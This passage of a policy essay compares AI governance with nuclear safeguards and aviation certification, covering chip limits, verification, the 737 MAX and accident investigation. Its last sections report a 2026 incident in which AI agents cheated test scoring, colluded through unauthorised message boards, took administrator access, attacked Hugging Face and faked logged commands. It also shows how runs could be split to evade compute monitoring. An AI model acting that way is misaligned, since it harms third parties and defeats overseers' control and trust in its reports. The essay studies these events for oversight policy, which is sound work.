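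The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their ordinary safeguards. A country that adopts it must report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mining, research on the fuel cycle and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. Adoption remains voluntary, but more than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

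In 1992, North Korea told IAEA inspectors that it had once extracted a small amount of plutonium. Their samples showed that it had done so several times, and they asked to see two sites where they suspected it had stored the waste. North Korea refused, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the violation, but the IAEA could only report it to the Security Council, whose permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted them to give up.

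In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) called the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, and said the agency had helped reverse most of the violations it discovered, except North Korea's. They counted Iran among the successes "thus far". Two years later, Israel and the US bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but Iran then restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

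### Chips in the place of uranium

When OpenAI's leaders proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023, they suggested that it could track computing power and energy use. Most later proposals centre on AI chips because, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb*, a bomb and an advanced AI model both need a limited physical input that few countries can supply.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for controlling AI chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large collections of chips are easy to detect because they use a great deal of electricity and need powerful cooling. Chips are also easier to withhold than ideas or files, because they are physical objects. Officials can count them and know how fast each one is, and few companies can make them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*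 (2025) opposes the nuclear model but also reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

In "Chips for Peace" (2024), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI adapted Eisenhower's bargain. The US and its allies would regulate their frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and jointly stop countries outside the group from undermining these rules, partly by controlling the supply of chips. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar arrangement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under his proposal, only countries with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips, as Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* explains.

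The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and require monitoring of clusters with more than about 16 leading chips. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since the limit on computing power would soon stop working otherwise. This restriction would be the hardest to enforce, because a researcher can work on an algorithm with a laptop.

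### How many chips a limit would catch

Consider a treaty that forbids any training run above 10^26 operations without approval. A chip like Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice, a large training run might use 40 percent of that capacity, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes:

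10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 32,000 chips. They would cost roughly a billion dollars and draw about 45 megawatts, including cooling, which is as much as a small city uses. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a building like that. But a developer can reach the same result with fewer chips:

| Change to the training run | Chips needed |
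|---|---|
| Original run of 90 days | 32,000 |
| Chips twice as fast | 16,000 |
| Run of 360 days | 8,000 |
| Training methods eight times as efficient | 4,000 |
| 360 days and the more efficient methods | 1,000 |

The first two changes leave the total number of operations at 10^26, so the run would still be illegal, though harder to spot. Better training methods are a more serious problem because they can make the run legal. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with one-eighth as many operations, or about 10^25, which is below the limit. Later research suggests that many of these gains appear mainly in very large runs, so small developers may benefit more slowly. Regulators could lower the threshold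 each year, but they would eventually have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses.

The developer could also divide the chips among several sites. Sixteen sites with 2,000 chips each would draw less than 3 megawatts apiece and look like ordinary data centres, so inspectors who looked only for huge buildings would miss them. Training this way is slower because the sites have to exchange updates over long distances, but researchers have found ways to make them communicate much less often.

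A limit on chips can slow the creation of dangerous models, but it does little once a model has been copied. A model may need 32,000 chips to train but only a handful to run, so someone who steals it or downloads a published version can use it without appearing in the chip accounts. The limit would therefore need to be combined with strict security at the laboratories and a rule on publishing the most dangerous models.

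### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors cannot tell from a count of chips whether the chips are training a forbidden model or recommending films. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, described a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of the training data and code. Inspectors would pick chips at random, repeat short stretches of the recorded training rather than the whole run, and check that the results matched the snapshots.

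Inspectors would not need to examine many chips either. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. Each chip chosen at random has a 96.8 percent chance of not having been used for the run, so the chance that inspectors would check 100 chips and miss the violation is 0.968^100, or about 4 percent. This assumes that they can read the chips' records reliably and that the country has declared all its chips. If the 32,000 chips are in a secret building, checking the declared million will reveal nothing, just as the checks at Tuwaitha revealed nothing about Iraq's electromagnets. To detect undeclared chips, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory and account for any that went missing. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, so those accounts would already have gaps.

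Mauricio Baker compared AI verification with nuclear arms control in earlier work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), he and several colleagues described six verification approaches that could back one another up. One uses security features built into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. They concluded that countries could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. They also warned that the same tools could help a government abuse its power.

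A more recent article in AI Frontiers argues that the US and China need not wait for such technology, because each could give auditors comprehensive access to its main AI companies. This is the quickest option, but the auditors could steal what they see. Nuclear scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to confirm that an object was a real warhead without revealing its design. They developed instruments that measure the object and show the inspector only "yes" or "no". AI inspectors would need something comparable, perhaps a secure computer that checks the training records and reports only whether they comply.

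Such inspections would also go beyond what the IAEA does, because the countries that most need checking are the leading AI powers, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states do not have to place their weapons programmes under safeguards. The better precedent is the series of treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles. New START, the last of these, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

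Negotiators can still make progress by choosing rules that they can check from outside. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that, by early 1963, the superpowers' dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests had come down to how many inspections each country would allow on its soil every year. The US wanted at least seven, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer, they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory, and continued testing underground. An AI treaty could similarly begin with the largest data centres, which satellites can see. It would leave out smaller sites, so it would be useful mainly while the most capable models need huge facilities.

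### Whether AI is too different and the record too weak

The international security specialists Afina and Lewis argue that inspections like the IAEA's would not work for AI. Nuclear material leaves measurable traces, and nobody can make a bomb without it, whereas AI is software that millions of people use. But they acknowledge that training an advanced model can take heavy investment and supercomputers, so their objection is much stronger against controls on the use and spread of finished models than against controls on the largest training runs. They would prefer a body like the UN's climate panel, which assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections. The scientific panel on AI that the UN created in August 2025 may help governments agree on the dangers, but it cannot detect whether a government is breaking its commitments.

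Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that countries will act together only once they agree that a threat is real and what it consists of. He thinks this agreement is missing for AI, and that nobody has established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. This year's incidents, in which agents escaped from test environments, have made loss of control less hypothetical without showing that it would be catastrophic. Governments can still develop the means of inspection before they agree on how to use them. Baker has stressed that this preparation would take years, so if governments wait for consensus before starting, they will have no way to act on it when they reach it. Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in *Going Nuclear?*, defend the nuclear model but agree that the world cannot wait as long for AI controls as it did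 for the IAEA.

An AI Frontiers article also objects that AI becomes militarily useful gradually, whereas even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. It makes sense to stop countries from getting a first bomb, but a country with a slightly worse AI model still gets most of the benefit. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty could divide countries into those with AI and those without. Arms control can also limit quantities, however. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and a treaty could similarly cap the size of training runs. The article's other main argument is harder to answer. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can make, and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make advanced chips. Chip controls would then provide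 some years to put other safety measures in place, while uranium controls have been useful for decades.

A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval.az published in Russian, questions how well international nuclear control worked. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them today. The essay gives much of the credit to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan stopped pursuing nuclear weapons under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after becoming democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the weapons enough to withstand pressure and acquired them. The essay also argues that luck helped prevent nuclear war, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

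In these examples, inspection was rarely enough by itself, but it helped, since the US could put pressure on an ally more effectively when it had evidence of what the ally was doing. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then compared its stocks of enriched uranium with its production records, so other governments could believe that the bombs were gone. A country that gives up a dangerous AI project will also need a way to prove it, and deleting a file proves little when there may be copies.

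### Countries with the technology and countries without

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently limits recognised nuclear-weapon status to the five countries that had tested a bomb by its deadline, however well other countries behave. India refused to sign partly for this reason, and its foreign minister later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse. The five still have their weapons, and many other governments think they have broken their promise to disarm. In 2017 more than 120 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

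An AI treaty could cause more resentment than a nuclear one because it would be harder to offer the excluded countries something valuable. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without being able to make bomb material. Klyman and Piliero point out that peaceful and dangerous uses of AI can't be separated in this way. A system that helps chemists design medicines could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A treaty that denied a country advanced chips could therefore also deny it better medicine and faster economic growth.

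O'Keefe's promise to share the benefits is meant to address this. Members could offer access to their models over the internet, with safeguards, while keeping the chips and model files in their own countries. Poorer countries would get most of the practical uses, but foreign companies and governments could withdraw that access. Sharing the technology itself would give poorer countries more independence but carry more risk. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

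The division did benefit the superpowers. The Soviet Union rejected international control in 1946, when it had no bomb, but supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when it had thousands and was protecting its own position. The US and China could similarly agree on rules that keep everyone else behind them. Belfield's condition would be fairer if any country could qualify by regulating AI well and a body independent of the leading powers decided which countries had done so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such arrangement.

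### Talks between the US and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The promise was easy to make, because neither military wanted to give up that decision, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping it.

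Trump and Xi went further in September 2026. The US announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue simply an AI dialogue in its statement. The announcement included no inspections and no limits on training. Klyman and Piliero had suggested a similar start, based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which American and Soviet warships kept a safe distance and gave warning of dangerous manoeuvres, but neither navy had to give up a ship. Klyman and Piliero thought countries could likewise give notice of dangerous AI incidents and large training runs.

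Each government still has strong reasons to go no further. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. Trump believes the US is slightly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while China thinks slowing down now would mean losing. Inspection could change this by making cheating harder to hide. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such agreements altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) think governing AI at home is more urgent. Domestic rules would also help with a treaty, since a government that does not know what its own laboratories are training cannot promise another government that they will stop.

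Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology. That resembles the IAEA's promotion of nuclear power more than its inspections, and it will appeal to countries that fear being disadvantaged by another permanent division. The Trump administration told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI, which leaves China with less competition for those countries' support.

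## Certifying aircraft and investigating accidents

Countries have found it easier to cooperate on aircraft than on nuclear weapons. Under a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944, they recognise one another's certificates for airliners that meet minimum international standards. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates and a separate agency investigates crashes. Dario Amodei has proposed the FAA as a model for regulating AI.

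### Approving the design, the factory and the aircraft

The FAA approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which rules apply and how the company will show it meets each one. For a large airliner, these rules normally stay fixed for five years after the application. The company then submits drawings and calculations and tests prototypes. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, lists two requirements among the tests: the airframe must survive at least 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service, and an engine's casing must contain the fragments when a fan blade breaks off at full power.

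To get a production certificate for its factory, a company must show that its quality controls will make every aircraft match the approved design. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. This certificate remains valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly. The aircraft must also stay within published limits, such as those on weight.

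Devanney would like the NRC to work like the FAA, because the FAA tells aircraft makers in advance which tests they must pass and does not change them halfway through. He also credits the FAA with admitting that crashes will happen, since it requires airlines to carry recorders designed to survive them.

A manufacturer can change an approved design by applying to amend its type certificate instead of seeking a new one. Parts that the change does not affect can often continue to meet older rules. The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is an amended version of a design that the FAA first approved in 1967.

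### One failure in a billion hours

Any failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers derived this number from old accident records. Airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that a new design might have 100 different failures capable of causing a catastrophe. To keep the total at one in 10 million hours, each of them could happen only once in:

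10 million × 100 = 1 billion hours

Certification guidance limits each type of catastrophic failure to about one per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to fly that many hours. But if there were 100 such types of failure and each happened as often as the guidance allows, the fleet would have a catastrophe about every three years.

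Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. A "major" failure, which reduces safety margins or adds a lot to the crew's work, is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours. An engineer who wrongly classifies a catastrophic failure as major can therefore accept a risk 10,000 times too high, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A programming error is there from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in 1993 that nobody could test a program long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The FAA instead accepts evidence of how carefully engineers wrote and checked the program. The industry standard DO-178C sets five levels of care, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software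 whose failure would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none.

At level A, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and test every condition that affects a decision. Suppose a program raises the air brakes on the wings only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. The first test makes both conditions true, and the brakes should rise. The second makes only the wheel condition false, the third makes only the engine condition false, and the brakes should stay down both times.

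Engineers cannot trace a requirement, such as refusing to help with a weapon, to any one of a language model's billions of parameters. The FAA has the same difficulty with AI in aircraft. In a 2024 roadmap, it separated systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, and proposed to move gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

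Approved private persons, often employees of the regulated firm, make most of the findings behind an FAA certificate on the agency's behalf. Congress authorised this practice, called delegation, in 1950. The FAA originally appointed individual engineers and dealt with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing without delegation would require roughly 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion.

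Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, so they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down. As first designed, MCAS worked only in sharp manoeuvres at high speed, needed signals from two different types of sensor, and could tilt the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and stopped requiring one of the two signals. One faulty sensor could now set it off, and it could act again seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

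Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight control software, in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. This classification let Boeing rely on a single sensor, which FAA policy would not have allowed if the failure had been classed as catastrophic. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency.

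Inside the FAA, too, only some staff knew about the 2016 change. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's flight test staff knew, while key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked those officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed because they thought it would activate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any.

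On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA reminded airlines of an existing emergency procedure. In December its analysts estimated that the worldwide fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the correction. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of failure and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

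Before the FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only when they agreed, and then only once each time. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022.

### The reforms of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA again approves the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work. Before delegating a finding on a critical design feature, the agency must check the company's assumptions about how people will react.

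Experts appointed under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's managers still had some opportunity to retaliate against these employees, though less than before. The month before, on 5 January, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX at nearly 15,000 feet because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died. Investigators blamed poor training, guidance and supervision at Boeing. They also faulted the FAA, whose inspections had not dealt with repeated problems in the company's paperwork.

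The 2020 law focused on how the FAA approves designs, but this failure happened in the factory. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and returned only part of that authority in September 2025. No airliner has had a design flaw as deadly as MCAS since the law passed, but few new designs have gone through the reformed process, so it is too early to credit the law.

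### How aviation learns from crashes and close calls

Investigators who worked for the FAA would sometimes have to blame their own employer. In 1974, the year it broke up the AEC, Congress passed a law separating the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Transportation Department. The board must investigate every civil aviation accident in the US, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), said in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, according to Fortune (2025).

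An airline must report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB can take the flight recorders and compel people to hand over evidence. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to help as "parties" because they know the aircraft best. But the NTSB decides what to investigate, controls what the parties release and writes the conclusions without them. *National Transportation Safety Board* recounts that RAND, a research organisation, judged in 2000 that these parties were "uniquely able to provide essential information".

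The board looks beyond whoever made the last mistake, which makes its findings more useful to other airlines. Homendy (2026) describes human error as a symptom of deeper failures. Courts cannot use the board's report as evidence in suits for damages. The hearings are public, and the staff present their final report at a public meeting (NTSB, 2026), but the board tries to keep cockpit recordings private. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that in 2026 people used AI to reconstruct cockpit audio from images of sound frequencies that the board had published after the UPS crash. The board then temporarily took down its public files on every crash.

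Aviation also collects reports of accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, much as Babcock & Wilcox failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island.

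The FAA began collecting confidential reports in 1975, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the program the next year. Its staff remove names before sharing what they learn, and the FAA waives the penalty for most accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports.

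Such reports prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that official records already listed 85 very close calls between helicopters and airliners near that airport in a little over three years.

The NTSB can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. By 2014 it had made about 14,000 recommendations, and the recipients had adopted 73 percent of them at least in part. The FAA, however, can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft probably share. The directive makes it illegal to fly the affected aircraft until the owner has done the required inspection or repair. The FAA used one to ground 171 aircraft the day after the Alaska Airlines blowout.

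Flying has become far safer over the past half-century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reis Torres (2024) calculated the worldwide risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight would die in an accident or attack:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
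| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The last period includes both MAX crashes. Devanney doubts that the FAA's rules had much to do with the improvement, since a manufacturer already knows that an unsafe aircraft could ruin it. Better engines and flight simulators certainly helped. But commercial pressure did not stop Boeing from relying on one sensor, and Devanney says the company survived because it had so little competition. Regulation also spread some of the safety technology. After the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots they are too close to the ground, and crashes of that type became much rarer.

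### Amodei's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He had supported laws that required only transparency while the risks were unclear, but he argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules. He wanted independent experts to test and audit the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous one.

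Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published with the essay. The framework covers developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, which Anthropic had called "an acceptable starting point". The spending and revenue tests exempt small companies, including any that train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic suggests a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually have to replace the one based on computing power.

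Testing would focus on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would run their own tests and publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months after the law passes, each would also need at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the uncensored report, have access to the most capable models, question the company, and publish its own judgement. A government agency could eventually do this work instead.

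Anthropic expects that companies would look for lenient evaluators. It suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, and that a common fund pay for them. These are good ways to address auditors' dependence on their clients. At Boeing, by contrast, the company's own employees did the checking.

The agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent political favouritism, Anthropic proposes that the agency would have to treat models with equal abilities alike, and that a developer could appeal quickly to a court. The agency might also have to sue to impose any penalty, with temporary measures available in an emergency. Anthropic had reason to worry about arbitrary decisions, since the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models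 that same month.

The plan would be considerably weaker than FAA certification, despite the comparison with aircraft. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for passenger service until the FAA approves the design, whereas an AI developer could release a model unless the agency found a violation. One suggested safeguard would also stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the outside evaluator found a model safe, an official who disagreed would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. Few people at the FAA understood MCAS well enough to challenge Boeing's account of it, but under this safeguard an AI regulator could be unable to act even on a danger it understood.

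Anthropic's plan also depends on institutions that barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's rival framework because policymakers would still have to develop its measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. Anthropic admits that there is no mature group of independent evaluators, so its plan has much the same gap.

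Amodei did not expect the aviation model to be enough for long. He wrote that the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, "look less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials". They would then threaten humanity as a whole and might need stricter rules. He gave severe biological risks as an example, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. But he thought it would be a mistake to write those rules before the danger was clearer.

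### The November appeal and its reception

By 30 November, the head of Anthropic had expanded his proposals in a new essay. It called for risk assessments before internal training and use as well as before release, and for tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government would be able to stop training if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.

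Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei compared this waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exception for safety research. The new plan addresses a serious weakness of the June framework, which would have let the government block a model's release but not its training.

Conservatives and progressives both criticised the essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in National Review on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Common Dreams quoted Representative Casar, who wants to ban AI that people cannot control, and reported that safety experts thought the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Others objected to the power the plan would give regulators or suspected Anthropic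 of protecting its own position. But The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* judged that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

### Certifying a model that changes

Once the FAA has approved an airliner, the manufacturer needs permission for any major change to the design. An AI developer can retrain a model in days, or make an unchanged model more dangerous by giving it a web browser or letting it work for longer without supervision. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, became deadly after a similar expansion of its role. Boeing gave it more control over the aircraft while having it rely on fewer types of sensor, and some FAA staff did not realise how important the change was.

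An AI certificate could therefore set operating limits, as an aircraft's does. It might specify which tools a model may use, how many copies may work together, and how long they may run before a person checks them. The developer would need approval to exceed these limits, even if it had not retrained the model. Such limits would work best inside the developer's own systems. Customers would be harder to supervise, and nobody could enforce the limits on a model whose weights had been published.

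Tests are harder to choose for a general-purpose AI model than for a wing. Engineers can estimate the greatest load a wing will bear and require it to survive 1.5 times that load, but no equivalent number describes everything people might ask of a model. Amodei warns in a footnote to his June essay that a fixed list of requirements could make a company devote 95 percent of its compliance work to things that matter very little, and says Anthropic has seen this problem with its own voluntary policy. He would rather have evaluators judge the overall risk, but developers would then no longer know in advance what counts as a pass, an advantage Devanney admires in aviation.

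The FAA's approval of factories is probably a better model for AI than its approval of designs, just as licensing a developer makes more sense than licensing each of its models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that periodic reviews of a whole company looked much more promising for assessing misaligned AI than the current practice of assessing each model at release. The missing bolts show that such reviews can also fail, especially when inspectors accept the company's records without checking them against what workers do.

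### The Hugging Face incident as an investigation

Accident investigation does not require a stable design or agreed tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI investigated the incident and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the closest AI has come to an outside accident investigation.

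The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills in which some tasks were impossible. Many looked for a way to cheat the automatic scoring, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Other companies can use this finding to check their own tests for impossible tasks and for shared services that let agents communicate.

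But the researchers worked on OpenAI's terms. They had six days on its premises, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. Both sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The investigation did not cover some of the first questions an NTSB investigator would ask: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and how the agents had learned to behave this way.

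The researchers also could not run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. On their first visit they received about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, the company supplied a partly overlapping set of nearly 1,200. This openness greatly improved the report, according to METR, but another company could refuse such requests.

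OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR says that OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those the report mentions, and that METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It admits that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. The NTSB does not depend on an invitation from Boeing to investigate accidents.

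The records were less reliable than a flight recorder's. Some were incomplete, and most did not show when each action happened. In about 7 percent of them, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run, though only in small experiments. The researchers had so much material that they relied on AI to read it, including one of the models that had taken part in the attack. A rule on AI recorders would help, and could require companies to keep a complete, timestamped log somewhere agents cannot reach.

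A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI's terms and called for access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. In September, senators from both parties demanded more information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

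Near misses also preceded this incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier evidence of trouble. According to METR, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and one gained administrator access to the shared software service in late June. Prompt reports of these events might have helped other developers, and perhaps Hugging Face, to prepare.

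Existing and proposed reporting rules might not have produced such a warning. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while California's deadline depends on the severity of the incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Anthropic's framework allows 15 days and would mainly require reports of stolen models, actual harm, and deception that significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. It might not cover an agent that only set up a message board, though near-miss systems exist to collect reports of this kind of event.

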